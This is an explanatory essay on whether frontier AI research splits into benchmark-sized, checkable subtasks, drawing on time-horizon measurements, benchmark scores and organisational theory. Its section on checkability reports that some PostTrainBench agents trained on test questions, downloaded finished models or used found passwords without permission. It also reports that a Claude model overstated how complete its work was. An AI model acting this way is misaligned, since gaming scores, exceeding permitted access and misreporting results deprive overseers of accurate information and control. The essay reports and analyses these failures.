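# Whether frontier AI research decomposes into benchmark-sized subtasks

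## How frontier AI research works and what benchmarks test

Frontier AI research is the scientific and engineering work that leading companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do to improve their most capable models. It includes inventing and testing new methods and engineering very large training runs. These companies now give parts of the work to AI agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps, for example to write code, run it and read the output. Agents do well on many research and engineering tasks that take a skilled person hours or days, as long as a computer can score the result.

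If frontier AI research is mostly a series of benchmark-sized tasks, an agent that can do each task can do most of the research. But if the main difficulty is joining the pieces, working at full scale or knowing a project's history, agents could score very well on the individual tasks and still be unable to do the research.

### One cycle of model development

A large language model is a network of many billions of adjustable numbers. To set them, training software repeatedly feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Most research ideas concern the choice of text, the network design, the training procedure or the speed of the code. Improving any one of these can produce a stronger model from the same computing power.

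Suppose a researcher suspects that a stricter filter on the training text would help. Training a frontier model to find out would cost far too much, so the researcher trains two small models that differ only in the filter and compares their errors. If the model trained on the filtered text makes fewer errors, the researcher runs ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one component to measure what it contributes. For a filter with four rules, this means training four more small models, each with one rule missing. The results might show that one rule produces all the improvement and another does slight harm.

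Someone then has to decide whether the idea is worth pursuing. A gain on a small model can shrink or vanish on a larger one, so the team may repeat the comparison at several sizes before it proposes the filter for the next large run. Other teams propose changes too, and all the changes that go into the run have to work together. The run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Engineers monitor it throughout, because a failing chip, a software bug or a sudden jump in the error can waste a lot of expensive computing time.

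This stage, pre-training, yields a model that is good at continuing text. Post-training turns it into a usable assistant or agent. The company trains the model further on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat the behavior that scores well. Throughout, the company evaluates the model's abilities and safety, and uses the results to help decide what to try next. In practice, these stages overlap and repeat.

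OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a similar list of steps from the inside. Researchers design improvements, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test ideas at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behavior during training, and integrate the winning ideas into a core training run. OpenAI adds that "capabilities advance when all the steps go right together" and that a failure at any step can hold back the entire loop. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes the cycle sound more routine in *Automating AI Research* (2026). He writes that people mostly take a system that works, scale up some aspect of it, see what breaks, find the engineering fix and scale it again. The two accounts describe much the same activity, but Clark stresses how ordinary the individual steps are, while OpenAI stresses how much they depend on one another. Much of the disagreement about automation starts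 from that difference in emphasis.

Small models, ablations and trial runs at intermediate sizes use experiment compute, the computing power a company spends on testing research ideas rather than on the final training run. There is never enough of it to try everything, and an episode at OpenAI in August 2026 suggests how much projects compete for it. After early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company required researchers to run the model in more secure environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2 percent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, enough to offset about 85 percent of the decline. When one project gives up chips, others put them to use within days, so a poor experiment takes up compute that another project could have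 used, even when an agent writes the code for almost nothing.

### What the work contains

Until recently nobody had published a detailed inventory of these activities. Economists who study automation usually rely on a US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks, but its closest entry to a frontier AI researcher begins with analyzing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything such a person does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a finer list. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, compiled it in June 2026 from published literature and brainstorming, and it contains over sixty tasks in six phases:

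| Phase | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, work done elsewhere |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions |

Each phase divides further. "Run", for instance, has three parts: monitoring runs, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the service that answers users' requests stable. Monitoring includes catching problems in a training run as they emerge and fixing them. Epoch AI also mentions deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe and writing a memo that summarizes a piece of work's takeaways. The compilers split a task whenever its parts seemed likely to be automated at very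 different times, and they made especially fine divisions around anything that calls for "taste", since people disagree most about that.

Every task has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 1, it is an occasional convenience, and at 2, it speeds up parts of a task that a person still drives and reviews. At 3, AI does large chunks under close direction, while the human "still makes calls and stitches things together". At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, and at 5, it needs little or no human involvement. The step from 3 to 4 is of most interest here because the AI takes over the work of combining the chunks.

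These ratings are Epoch AI's own subjective estimates. Evidence from working researchers suggests a fairly steep slope between the phases, with building and running well ahead of deciding. At a workshop in July 2025 that brought together AI companies, academics, government and civil society, engineering work, and coding above all, appeared to be among the areas where AI helped most, as Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report. A year later, when OpenAI sorted its own agents' output by Epoch AI's phases, high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction. (That measure probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, since a decision takes fewer words than a program whoever makes it.)

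A task list also can't fully show how close full automation is. Epoch AI says it does not know which tasks AI would have to take over before progress sped up dramatically. New tasks may appear as old ones disappear, and some may stop mattering. For example, AI systems might not need the memo if they share information in other ways. Even if every task were rated 5, the tasks together might not make up the whole job.

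### What a benchmark-sized task is

A benchmark is a standard set of test problems. Benchmarks relevant to AI research mostly consist of self-contained tasks that take a skilled person anywhere from minutes to a few days. Each of these tasks has a stated goal, a supplied working environment and an automatic score.

RE-Bench is the best-known early example. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in 2024 to compare agents with human experts on stand-alone problems in AI research and engineering, using different time budgets. Agents did better over the first two hours and people did better after that, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, an article from around the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. Agents of that period made quick early gains but could not keep improving during long, open-ended work. The test was easier for them because its problems did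 not require familiarity with a complex codebase or a large body of earlier work. Charles Foster of METR called the benchmark "an early warning sign", with a big gap between it and what automating AI research would require.

Humans have since lost that lead on much of this kind of work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that by November 2026 public models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks.

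In one task that Anthropic uses to test its own models, the agent receives working code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, without specialized AI chips, and has to make it run as fast as possible. The score is the speedup over the original code. Anthropic expects a human researcher to need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Clark reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of 2.9 times in May 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 16.5 times that November, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52 times in April 2026.

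Making training code faster is real research engineering that companies value. It is also unusually easy to test, because the goal is already chosen, all the relevant code is in one place, and timing the code shows whether the agent succeeded. An engineer with the same assignment inside a company would also have to ask whether the faster code still works with everyone else's changes on thousands of chips, and whether speed was the right thing to work on.

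Fewer benchmarks exist for higher-level research skills. Toner and colleagues rank research skills in four levels, from lowest to highest: software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. When they wrote in January 2026, there were several benchmarks for the first level, a few for the second, and none that they knew of for the top two. This is partly because a realistic test of research strategy would need codebases, datasets and records of past experiments, which companies keep private. Even with that material, it would be hard to judge the quality of the answers.

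### Time horizon

Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, and many soon approach their maximum. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed a common unit, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

The procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out, begins with people. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. In its simplest form the curve is

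P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b were 1, an agent with a horizon of eight hours would succeed on two thirds of four-hour tasks and on one third of sixteen-hour tasks.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. An agent also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

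METR also restricts what counts as a long task. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could solve one each. A typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. So a rising time horizon is evidence that agents can do some work whose steps depend on each other, at least within a single well-specified assignment.

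Horizons have risen steeply on METR's January 2026 task set, from about four minutes for GPT-4 (2023) to one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

The trend is more reliable than the exact figures. When METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks and changed its testing software, its time horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the larger set that were eight hours or longer; the other lengths were estimates. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from three minutes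 to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Two views of what follows

Some observers expect agents with these abilities to automate most AI research by chaining together more and more short tasks. Clark notes that much of what AI researchers do, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, takes a person a few hours, and that the field advances mostly through methodical engineering, with only occasional radical new ideas. Clark estimates at least a 60 percent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

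Others expect the remaining work to be hard to automate. Toner and colleagues record their reasoning that the tasks AI now automates are systematically easier to define, describe and assess than the rest. Fast progress on these tasks would bring researchers sooner to work that has imprecise goals, depends on a great deal of context or has no clear measure of success, and the pace of that work would limit the pace of research overall.

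## What it means for research to split into subtasks

The idea that agents could automate research by chaining short tasks together combines three claims. The first is that people can list the work as subtasks. The second, separability, is that an agent can do each subtask, and someone can judge the result, without knowing the rest of the project. The third, sufficiency, is that doing every subtask well is enough for the project to succeed.

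The claim about listing is by far the weakest of these. Epoch AI's inventory shows that it holds for AI research, but someone could draw up a similar list for almost any job, including writing a novel. Lists also tend to leave things out. The essay *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* points to high-level skills that people use throughout the workday but never put on a to-do list. For example, a researcher might notice in passing that a colleague's result looks too good.

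A high benchmark score shows that an agent can do isolated, scored tasks. It predicts success in research only if three claims roughly hold: the research consists of such tasks, the tasks stay isolated and scorable inside a real project, and the completed tasks combine into the research result. If a person must supply missing context or assemble the pieces, the agent may still save a lot of work, but its score doesn't measure how much.

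Adding an item such as "make everything work together" can always make a list of subtasks sufficient. But whoever takes on that item needs to know about all the others, so it isn't separable.

### Safes, rooms and weak connections

A list of subtasks guarantees little, as an example from Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) shows. A safe has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average, half of the 100¹⁰ possibilities. If the safe is defective and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, the burglar will need about 50 attempts per dial, or 500 in all.

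Both safes have the same ten subtasks and open once every dial is right, so both have sufficiency. Only the clicking safe has separability, because the burglar can tell whether each dial is right independently of the other nine. A benchmark's automatic score works like the click, and skill at finding settings that click helps little with a silent safe.

Parts of real systems usually affect one another at least slightly. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, then after several hours those within each room have almost the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the whole building is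 at nearly one temperature.

Let rᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference between them. This rate is large for neighbors in the same room, at most a small value ε for neighbors separated by a room wall, and zero for cubicles with no common wall. As a result, each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, it depends on them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building.

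AI research would split into subtasks if, for example, a team working on a filter for training text could ignore other teams for weeks and then need only a summary from each, such as how much memory a new network design uses. In that case, an agent could do the filter work from a short briefing, which would not be enough if the right filter depended on the details of everyone else's changes.

Simon expected complex things that people manage to build to have this structure, and he illustrated why with two watchmakers whose watches have a thousand parts. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart at every interruption. Simon estimated that if the chance of interruption is one percent per part, the second watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long per watch as the first. He also thought that formal organizations are nearly decomposable, since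 most employees deal mainly with a few colleagues.

That is some indirect support for the view that research splits well, but we can't tell from who talks to whom in a company how its technical changes interact once they are all in one model. Simon also warned that important systems that lack this structure may largely escape our understanding, so the parts of research we understand well could be unrepresentative.

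*Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on this work, raises another difficulty, causal non-linearity. In the building, a small heat leak has a small effect. But in a training run, one change might make the numbers inside a network slightly larger without visible harm, until a second change pushes them past the largest value the chips' number format can hold and the run fails. Before the failure, the two changes would seem only weakly connected.

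### The cost of dividing work

Even when people can divide a job, coordinating the parts may take a lot of effort. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks (1975) distinguished tasks by how much extra workers speed them up. Reaping wheat is perfectly partitionable, because reapers can work side by side without communicating. Bearing a child takes nine months no matter how many women are involved, and Brooks thought that many software tasks are similar because debugging is sequential.

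Most shared work requires some communication. Every new worker needs training in the goals and the plan, so training effort grows in proportion to the number of workers. If each part must also be coordinated with every other part, n parts have n(n − 1)/2 links, or 45 for ten parts and 4,950 for a hundred. In tasks with complex interrelationships, this communication can take more time than dividing the work saves. Brooks considered building large software systems to be such a task and concluded that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

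Brooks's rule for scheduling is also evidence about sufficiency. It sets aside one-sixth of the time for writing code and half for testing, and half of that testing is done once all the components are available. Few of the projects Brooks examined had planned to spend half their time on testing, but most did. Many were on schedule until the system test, when the programmers had finished the parts but still had much of the work to do.

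These proportions come from one manager's experience of programming half a century ago, so they are weak evidence of the proportions in AI research today. An agent can read a project plan far faster than a new employee can, which shortens training, but the number of links between interdependent parts is the same whoever does the work.

### Knowing the parts and knowing how they fit

Some companies have failed at new products even though they were expert in nearly every part. Henderson and Clark explained this in *Architectural Innovation* (1990) by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. Component knowledge covers how to design and build each part, while architectural knowledge covers how the parts link together into a working whole. A ceiling fan maker knows about blades, motors and controls, but these parts affect one another differently in a small portable fan.

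Their main evidence comes from the companies that made aligners, machines that hold a patterned mask over a silicon wafer while light prints the pattern onto it. In 1973 Kasper Instruments had about half the market for contact aligners, in which the mask touches the wafer. Proximity aligners use much the same parts but hold the mask slightly above the wafer to avoid damage. The mechanism that sets this gap has to be far more precise than in a contact aligner, and its precision depends as much on how engineers integrate it with the rest of the machine as on its own design.

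Kasper treated the new machine as a modified contact aligner and changed the gap mechanism only slightly. When customers complained about its accuracy, Kasper attributed many of the complaints to errors in wafer processing, which had been the usual cause of trouble with contact aligners. When Canon introduced a much better proximity aligner, a Kasper team evaluated it by the criteria used for Kasper's own machines and declared it a copy. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

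Henderson and Clark acknowledge that Kasper also lacked some component knowledge and had manufacturing and management problems. Their example of a car hood has fewer such complications. In the 1970s, engineers at one automaker used their traditional methods to design a hood from a new, stronger and thinner steel. Those methods had worked well with ordinary steel, "although no one knew quite why," but the new hood vibrated with the engine in testing.

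Henderson and Clark argue that architectural knowledge becomes implicit once a design is stable. It survives in habits, in who meets whom, and in which information people have learned to ignore. An inventory based on what engineers say they do could therefore omit it, and a part that is no longer good enough could still score well on a test designed for the old product.

### Factored cognition and relay programming

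Factored cognition is the hypothesis that many workers can solve hard intellectual problems together even if each sees only a small piece. The research organization Ought studied it because of a proposal for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The proposal is to train a system to imitate people on short, explicit steps of thinking and then combine many of those steps, which works only if difficult thinking can be split this way.

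Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each. If every copy can delegate to 100 more, the second layer has 10,000 workers. It remains unclear which problems would be unsolvable this way because nobody has time to understand them.

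*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) describes an experiment from late 2018, associated with Ought, that tried a simple way of splitting work among people. In it, 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles that required both mathematical insight and code. Each player had ten minutes, then handed a shared document of notes and a code editor to someone who had not seen the earlier work. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The players started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours in total and solved four.

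The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because one line of code set the first digit of a number incorrectly. No one found the error, since finding it in ten minutes would have required understanding both the puzzle and a large program. One participant recalled opening some problems to find ten pages of notes and no clear next step. On another puzzle, the notes called for a fast test of whether a number is prime, which was easy to write in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

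So players made progress where an earlier player had created a separable subtask, and they struggled where they still had to understand the whole problem. The solution rate is much weaker evidence. Forty-eight hours over 40 puzzles is an average of 72 minutes each, less time than one person would have needed for some of them. The players also had little experience handing work over, and nobody rigorously compared them with people working alone. Goldhaber, who led the project, thought it supported no real conclusion about factored cognition as a whole.

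Ought later tried dividing the evaluation of arguments instead. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports that people who judged only the main claim did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. Judgments of the separate steps in the supporting arguments did better, but participants disagreed so much that the outcome depended on how Ought combined their answers. People could judge the pieces to some extent, but this did not reliably produce a correct judgment of the whole.

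### Three cases from AI research

The three claims are easier to tell apart in actual AI work. In a hyperparameter sweep, researchers train the same small model many times with different hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, and keep the best. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment to the model is. Testing every combination of five learning rates and four batch sizes (the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment) takes 20 runs. An agent can carry out any one of these runs from a line of instructions, the final error is the score, and the lowest error identifies the best combination tried. All three claims hold, and the work is easy to divide.

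Whether a project is separable depends on how it is divided into subtasks. A hyperparameter sweep is separable when each subtask is a run, but it may not be when one agent looks for the best learning rate and another looks for the best batch size. The best learning rate usually depends on the batch size, so the two answers may work badly together.

Taking a new optimizer to a large training run splits only partly into subtasks. An optimizer is the rule that turns the measured error into adjustments to the model's numbers. A team can readily list the work: write the code, compare the new rule with the old one on small models, adapt it to run across thousands of chips, repeat the comparison at larger sizes, and launch and monitor the run. The code and the small comparisons are fairly separable, as long as someone tunes the old optimizer as carefully as the new one. Adapting the rule to thousands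 of chips is less separable, because it depends on how the rest of the training software divides the model among them. It is most doubtful that the subtasks are sufficient, because every early test could be correct and the optimizer could still fail in the large run if its advantage shrinks with size or it conflicts with another team's change.

Choosing the next model's architecture, the overall design of its network, is even harder. Agents could survey the options, test small versions and estimate the cost of each. But the right choice also depends on which chips the company will have, how much text it can train on, what customers will use the model for and what other teams are planning. A design that saves memory when the model answers users might slow down training or weaken the model's handling of long documents. Even with excellent reports on each of these, someone still has to weigh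 them against each other. The decision is also hard to score afterward, because the company will rarely train the rejected design at full size for comparison.

### Hard to split or not yet split

Some work is hard to divide only because nobody has had a reason to divide it. An engineer who has spent two years with a piece of training software can fix it more quickly than explain it, so nobody has written the instructions and tests that a stranger would need, though someone could. In the relay experiment, a small automatic test of the faulty function on its own might well have exposed the error that defeated 41 players.

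Other work is hard to split because the information needed to judge a part doesn't exist until the whole does. If two changes interfere only in a very large model, people testing each change separately won't find the problem, even with better instructions. They must test both changes together at a size where the effect appears, which may take nearly as much compute as the real run. Sequential work such as debugging has a similar limit, since nobody can list and assign all the bugs at the start.

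These situations are often hard to tell apart in advance. Simon's later paper *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* describes the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems as vague and fluid. One test is to give a subtask to a capable stranger, improve the instructions after each failure and see whether the failures stop. If they do, the obstacle was missing documentation or a missing test. If they continue after the team has written down everything it knows, the subtask probably depends on something the team can learn only from the assembled system.

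Experience can make a subtask separable, and a design change can undo that. In Henderson and Clark's account of fans, the people who design the controls may gradually learn that they need to know the motor's torque and power but almost nothing about its materials, so they can work from a short specification. A new material or layout can make such a specification inadequate, as the automaker's engineers discovered with their hood. So in AI research, a subtask that is separable for one generation of models may need to be checked against the whole system again when the design changes.

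## The case that most of the work is short, checkable engineering

Jack Clark's essay of May 2026 is the fullest statement of the view that agents can automate AI research by doing ordinary tasks one after another. Clark relies on public evidence, such as papers, benchmark scores and released products. The essay doesn't set the argument out formally, but it amounts to five premises and a conclusion:

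1. AI researchers spend most of their time on engineering.
2. Most pieces of that engineering take a skilled person a few hours, which is within the time horizon of current agents.
3. It is usually quick and cheap to check whether a piece succeeded.
4. Agents can chain the pieces together and manage other agents.
5. The field advances mainly because people scale up a working system, see what breaks and fix it.

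Conclusion: AI can advance AI without radical new ideas.

The first four premises imply that agents can do most of the hours of work in AI research, but not that this work is what makes models better. The premise about scaling fills this gap, because if progress comes from a loop of routine engineering, doing that engineering well is enough for progress.

### How researchers spend their time

Interviews with researchers are better evidence on this point than Clark's essay, which offers little more than Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1 percent inspiration and 99 percent perspiration. For *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each. All had published at leading conferences or had similar experience, and four had worked on large language models at frontier companies or on leading open models. Three worked, or had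 recently worked, at large AI companies, and the rest were in open-source projects, a start-up or graduate school.

All eight described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. One said that debugging takes up about 70 percent of coding time if it includes everything after the code first fails. Six stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses are extremely important, but their descriptions suggested that these take little separate time.

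Owen also showed the participants two proposed tests for agents. In one, the agent replaces a model's attention mechanism, the part that relates words to one another, with a version that needs less compute, then trains the model a little more and measures the result. In the other, it fixes a bug that appears when a chip runs several streams of work at once. Six of the eight thought that an agent able to do one or both kinds of work would make a substantial difference, for instance by automating half or more of their hours. Individual estimates varied widely. For the attention experiment, one participant estimated a saving of 60 percent of working time and another "hours or days in a multi-month project".

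These are rough estimates, and Owen did not measure anyone's working hours. The sample also only partly represents frontier work. People who ran small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task, while those involved in large-scale training described running experiments as a significant challenge. One of them painstakingly kept a spreadsheet of training jobs and had to consult the scheduling software's documentation to submit them. So engineering could take up even more time at a frontier company, but some of it would be work on large clusters, which Owen found less well documented in benchmarks and publications.

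The more serious objection is that the time a task takes doesn't show how much it matters. One participant pointed out that if a researcher picks an unimportant topic, the rest of the project goes in that direction. Suppose a researcher spends one week choosing an idea and nineteen weeks testing it. Testing takes 95 percent of the time, but a bad choice wastes all twenty weeks. An agent that did the testing in two days would remove nearly all the labor without improving the idea.

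Automating the engineering would let the same researcher test ten ideas and keep the best, so each choice would matter less. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay on automated AI research, similarly argues that models may not need great insights if a brilliant researcher can use many automated juniors to test ideas. This works best for ideas that small experiments can settle. If a fair test needs thousands of chips, the chips are most of the cost, and the company still has to choose carefully which ideas to test.

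Two participants also cautioned that researchers may need to know the details of an implementation to understand their results. One said that writing something new yourself, and seeing every decision it involves, is part of doing good research. On this view, some engineering time produces understanding as well as code, and handing the coding to an agent could lose some of that understanding. Owen's shorter account, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, includes one participant's warning that the effect of automation could vary greatly between instances of a task, so a task's share of working hours may be a poor guide to the overall effect of automating it.

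### Scores on hours-long tasks

Clark's main evidence that agents can do the individual pieces comes from benchmarks. The table combines Clark's figures with the MLE-bench leaderboard and a later result for training speed. The education company Data Science Dojo reported that later result from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.

| Test | What the agent does | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | Gets a published paper's code running and answers questions about the output | 21.5% in September 2024; 95.5% in December 2025 |
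| MLE-bench | Enters 75 past machine learning contests and tries to reach medal standard | 16.9% in October 2024; 61.3% in February 2026 |
| PostTrainBench | Post-trains a small language model in ten hours | 25–28% for the best agents in April 2026; 51% for the developers' own versions |
| Anthropic's training-speed task | Speeds up code that trains a small language model | 2.9 times in May 2025; 52 times in April 2026; 69.6 times in June 2026 |

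CORE-Bench, the benchmark closest to being solved, tests whether an agent can install the right software, run the code from someone else's paper and find the answers in its output. One of its creators declared it solved in December 2025, after an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.5 percent. Researchers often do this work, and it can be tedious, but it doesn't include choosing the research question or writing the code.

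*MLE-Bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) leaves more to the agent. Its contests come from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. The score is the share of contests in which the agent would have won at least a bronze medal, which in the largest contests means finishing in the top tenth. Clark gives a best score of 64.4 percent for February 2026. The top leaderboard entry scores 77.8 percent, but its makers acknowledge that it uses test answers that leaked into some of the contest files. The best entries without a known leak score 61.3 percent. One of these, MLEvolve, won medals in 80 percent of the low-complexity contests and 42 percent of the high-complexity ones.

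PostTrainBench is the closest of the four to a real research project. According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page, the agent gets a model with one to four billion parameters, a single high-end chip and ten hours. It has no starter code and must choose which data and training methods to use. The best agent in the *PostTrainBench* paper scored 27.9 percent, against 51.1 percent for the versions released by the models' own developers. Those developers were not limited to ten hours on one chip, so the agents were at a disadvantage. Agents did better with a narrow target. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's small models to score 89 percent on a test of using software functions, against 67 percent for Google's own version.

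Clark acknowledges that every benchmark has flaws and puts more weight on the overall trend. Combining many tests helps when each has a different flaw, but all four of these tests have a stated goal and an automatic score, as do most of the others Clark cites. If agents are much better at tasks with those features than at other tasks, more tests of the same kind won't reveal the difference.

Some evidence suggests that good scores don't carry over even to similar work. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia et al., 2026) tested three agents from the MLE-bench leaderboard on medical-imaging contests, using models from the GPT-5, Gemini and Claude families. The agents had to do everything from preparing the data to submitting an entry, and most entries ranked in the 0th percentile compared with human experts. The paper attributes the failures to gaps in both domain knowledge and engineering. Models probably know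 more about training language models than about medical scans, so this result may be too pessimistic about AI research, but it does show that an agent can win medals in one set of contests and do very badly in another.

Clark concludes from the time-horizon evidence that people can trust agents to work alone on tasks that would take a person tens of hours. But the longest horizon Clark cites is about 12 hours, and an agent with that horizon fails about half of all 12-hour tasks. Even for the more recent 27-hour horizon, METR's success curve with b equal to 1 gives a success rate of 1/(1 + 4/27), or about 87 percent, on four-hour tasks. An agent with that success rate is very useful to a team that checks its results, but without checks the team would build on failed work about one time in eight.

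### How much of the work is checkable

Clark's strongest examples are tasks whose results are easy to check. One is designing kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. A faster kernel saves computing power whenever a company trains or runs a model, and a computer can test both its speed and its correctness. Clark concedes that this makes kernel design unusually suitable for AI.

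But a high score doesn't always mean the agent did the work. Some agents in PostTrainBench trained their models on the test questions. Others downloaded an already post-trained version, or found passwords for paid AI services and used them without permission to generate training data. The leaks in MLE-bench create a similar problem. In one contest, agents must predict whether an online request for a free pizza succeeds, but one column of the data can contain the giver's username, which reveals the answer. Such flaws are usually easy to fix once someone notices them, and the maintainers of MLE-bench plan a corrected version. Until then, the automatic score is wrong, and a person has to inspect what the agent did.

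Negative results are also hard to check. One of Owen's participants imagined asking an agent to try a method from a paper. If the agent reports that the method failed, the researcher can't tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake. Finding out means going through the code or repeating the experiment, which may cancel much of the time saved. Another participant said bugs are much harder to fix when the code runs normally but gives incorrect numbers than when it stops with an error message, which at least shows that something is wrong.

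One reply is that AI can also do the checking. Clark observes that people at frontier companies increasingly use AI systems to write tests and check code. This works well when the tests are good, but it depends on agents reporting their own work accurately. In September 2026 Anthropic listed the main weaknesses its staff had seen in Claude Mythos 5.1 during ordinary use. The model often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was and failed to verify important claims. These faults matter less when a reliable automatic score is available, which is another reason to expect agents to do better on benchmarks than in a research team.

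### Joining the pieces

There is less evidence that agents can combine pieces into a project than that they can do each piece. Clark mentions coding products in which one agent supervises several others, and an experiment at Anthropic in which a team of agents working on an AI safety problem found techniques that beat a method designed by the company's staff. But the experiment was fairly small, the techniques had not yet carried over to a production model, and a person had chosen both the problem and the starting direction. Small error rates also add up over a long chain of tasks.

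Daniel Paleka argues in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* that a large project contains a lot of "dark matter", work that fits no task category. Paleka's central examples are coming up with ideas and having the taste to tell which are good. These skills are hard to train because evidence that an idea was good is sparse and arrives long after the idea. If that is right, agents could handle longer and longer tasks without ever learning these skills.

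Data on how people use coding agents is consistent with Paleka's view. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The sessions cover users in many occupations, not just AI researchers, and people may choose to do the planning themselves even where Claude could do it.

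Another Anthropic experiment suggests that some of the research work that benchmarks miss may also break down into tasks. The company took difficult moments from real research sessions and tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than the human researcher had. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's success rate rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. The article describes daily research as largely a chain of such decisions. But choosing the next step is easier than choosing the project, because the model already has the goal and the results so far.

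The strongest evidence that success on separate tasks does not readily extend to whole projects comes from companies that use these models every day. By September 2026, recent Claude models had beaten the highest human scores on many of Anthropic's automated AI research tasks, and the company did not run those tasks on Mythos 5.1. But its staff had used Mythos 5.1 extensively in their own work and found that it was not close to being able to replace Anthropic's researchers and engineers, especially the more senior ones. METR (2026) separately evaluated the next version, Claude Mythos 5.2, and found it substantially better than an earlier Claude model on tasks with verifiable results, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

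Clark's conclusion could still hold, since AI could advance AI long before it can replace every researcher. Paleka defends a more modest version. Companies could train agents to turn instructions into code, run experiments, look for bugs and flag anything that looks wrong. These tasks take up a lot of researchers' time, and the way to collect training data for them is clear. Even if agents never learned to do the rest, people would get results sooner and could improve their ideas faster. Paleka therefore thinks that tests of whether AI can do research alone are weak evidence of how much it is speeding research up.

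### Scaling, fixing and inventing

Hyperdimensional supports the premise that the field advances by scaling and fixing, describing AI research as mostly a "grinding pursuit" of small gains. Its illustration, which uses invented numbers, is a company with 1,000 research and engineering staff, of whom 800 look for improvements within current methods and 200 explore new ones. It also cites real evidence that research and engineering overlap: OpenAI gives people in both roles the title "Member of the Technical Staff". The shared title suggests that the same people do both kinds of work, but it doesn't show that both are equally routine.

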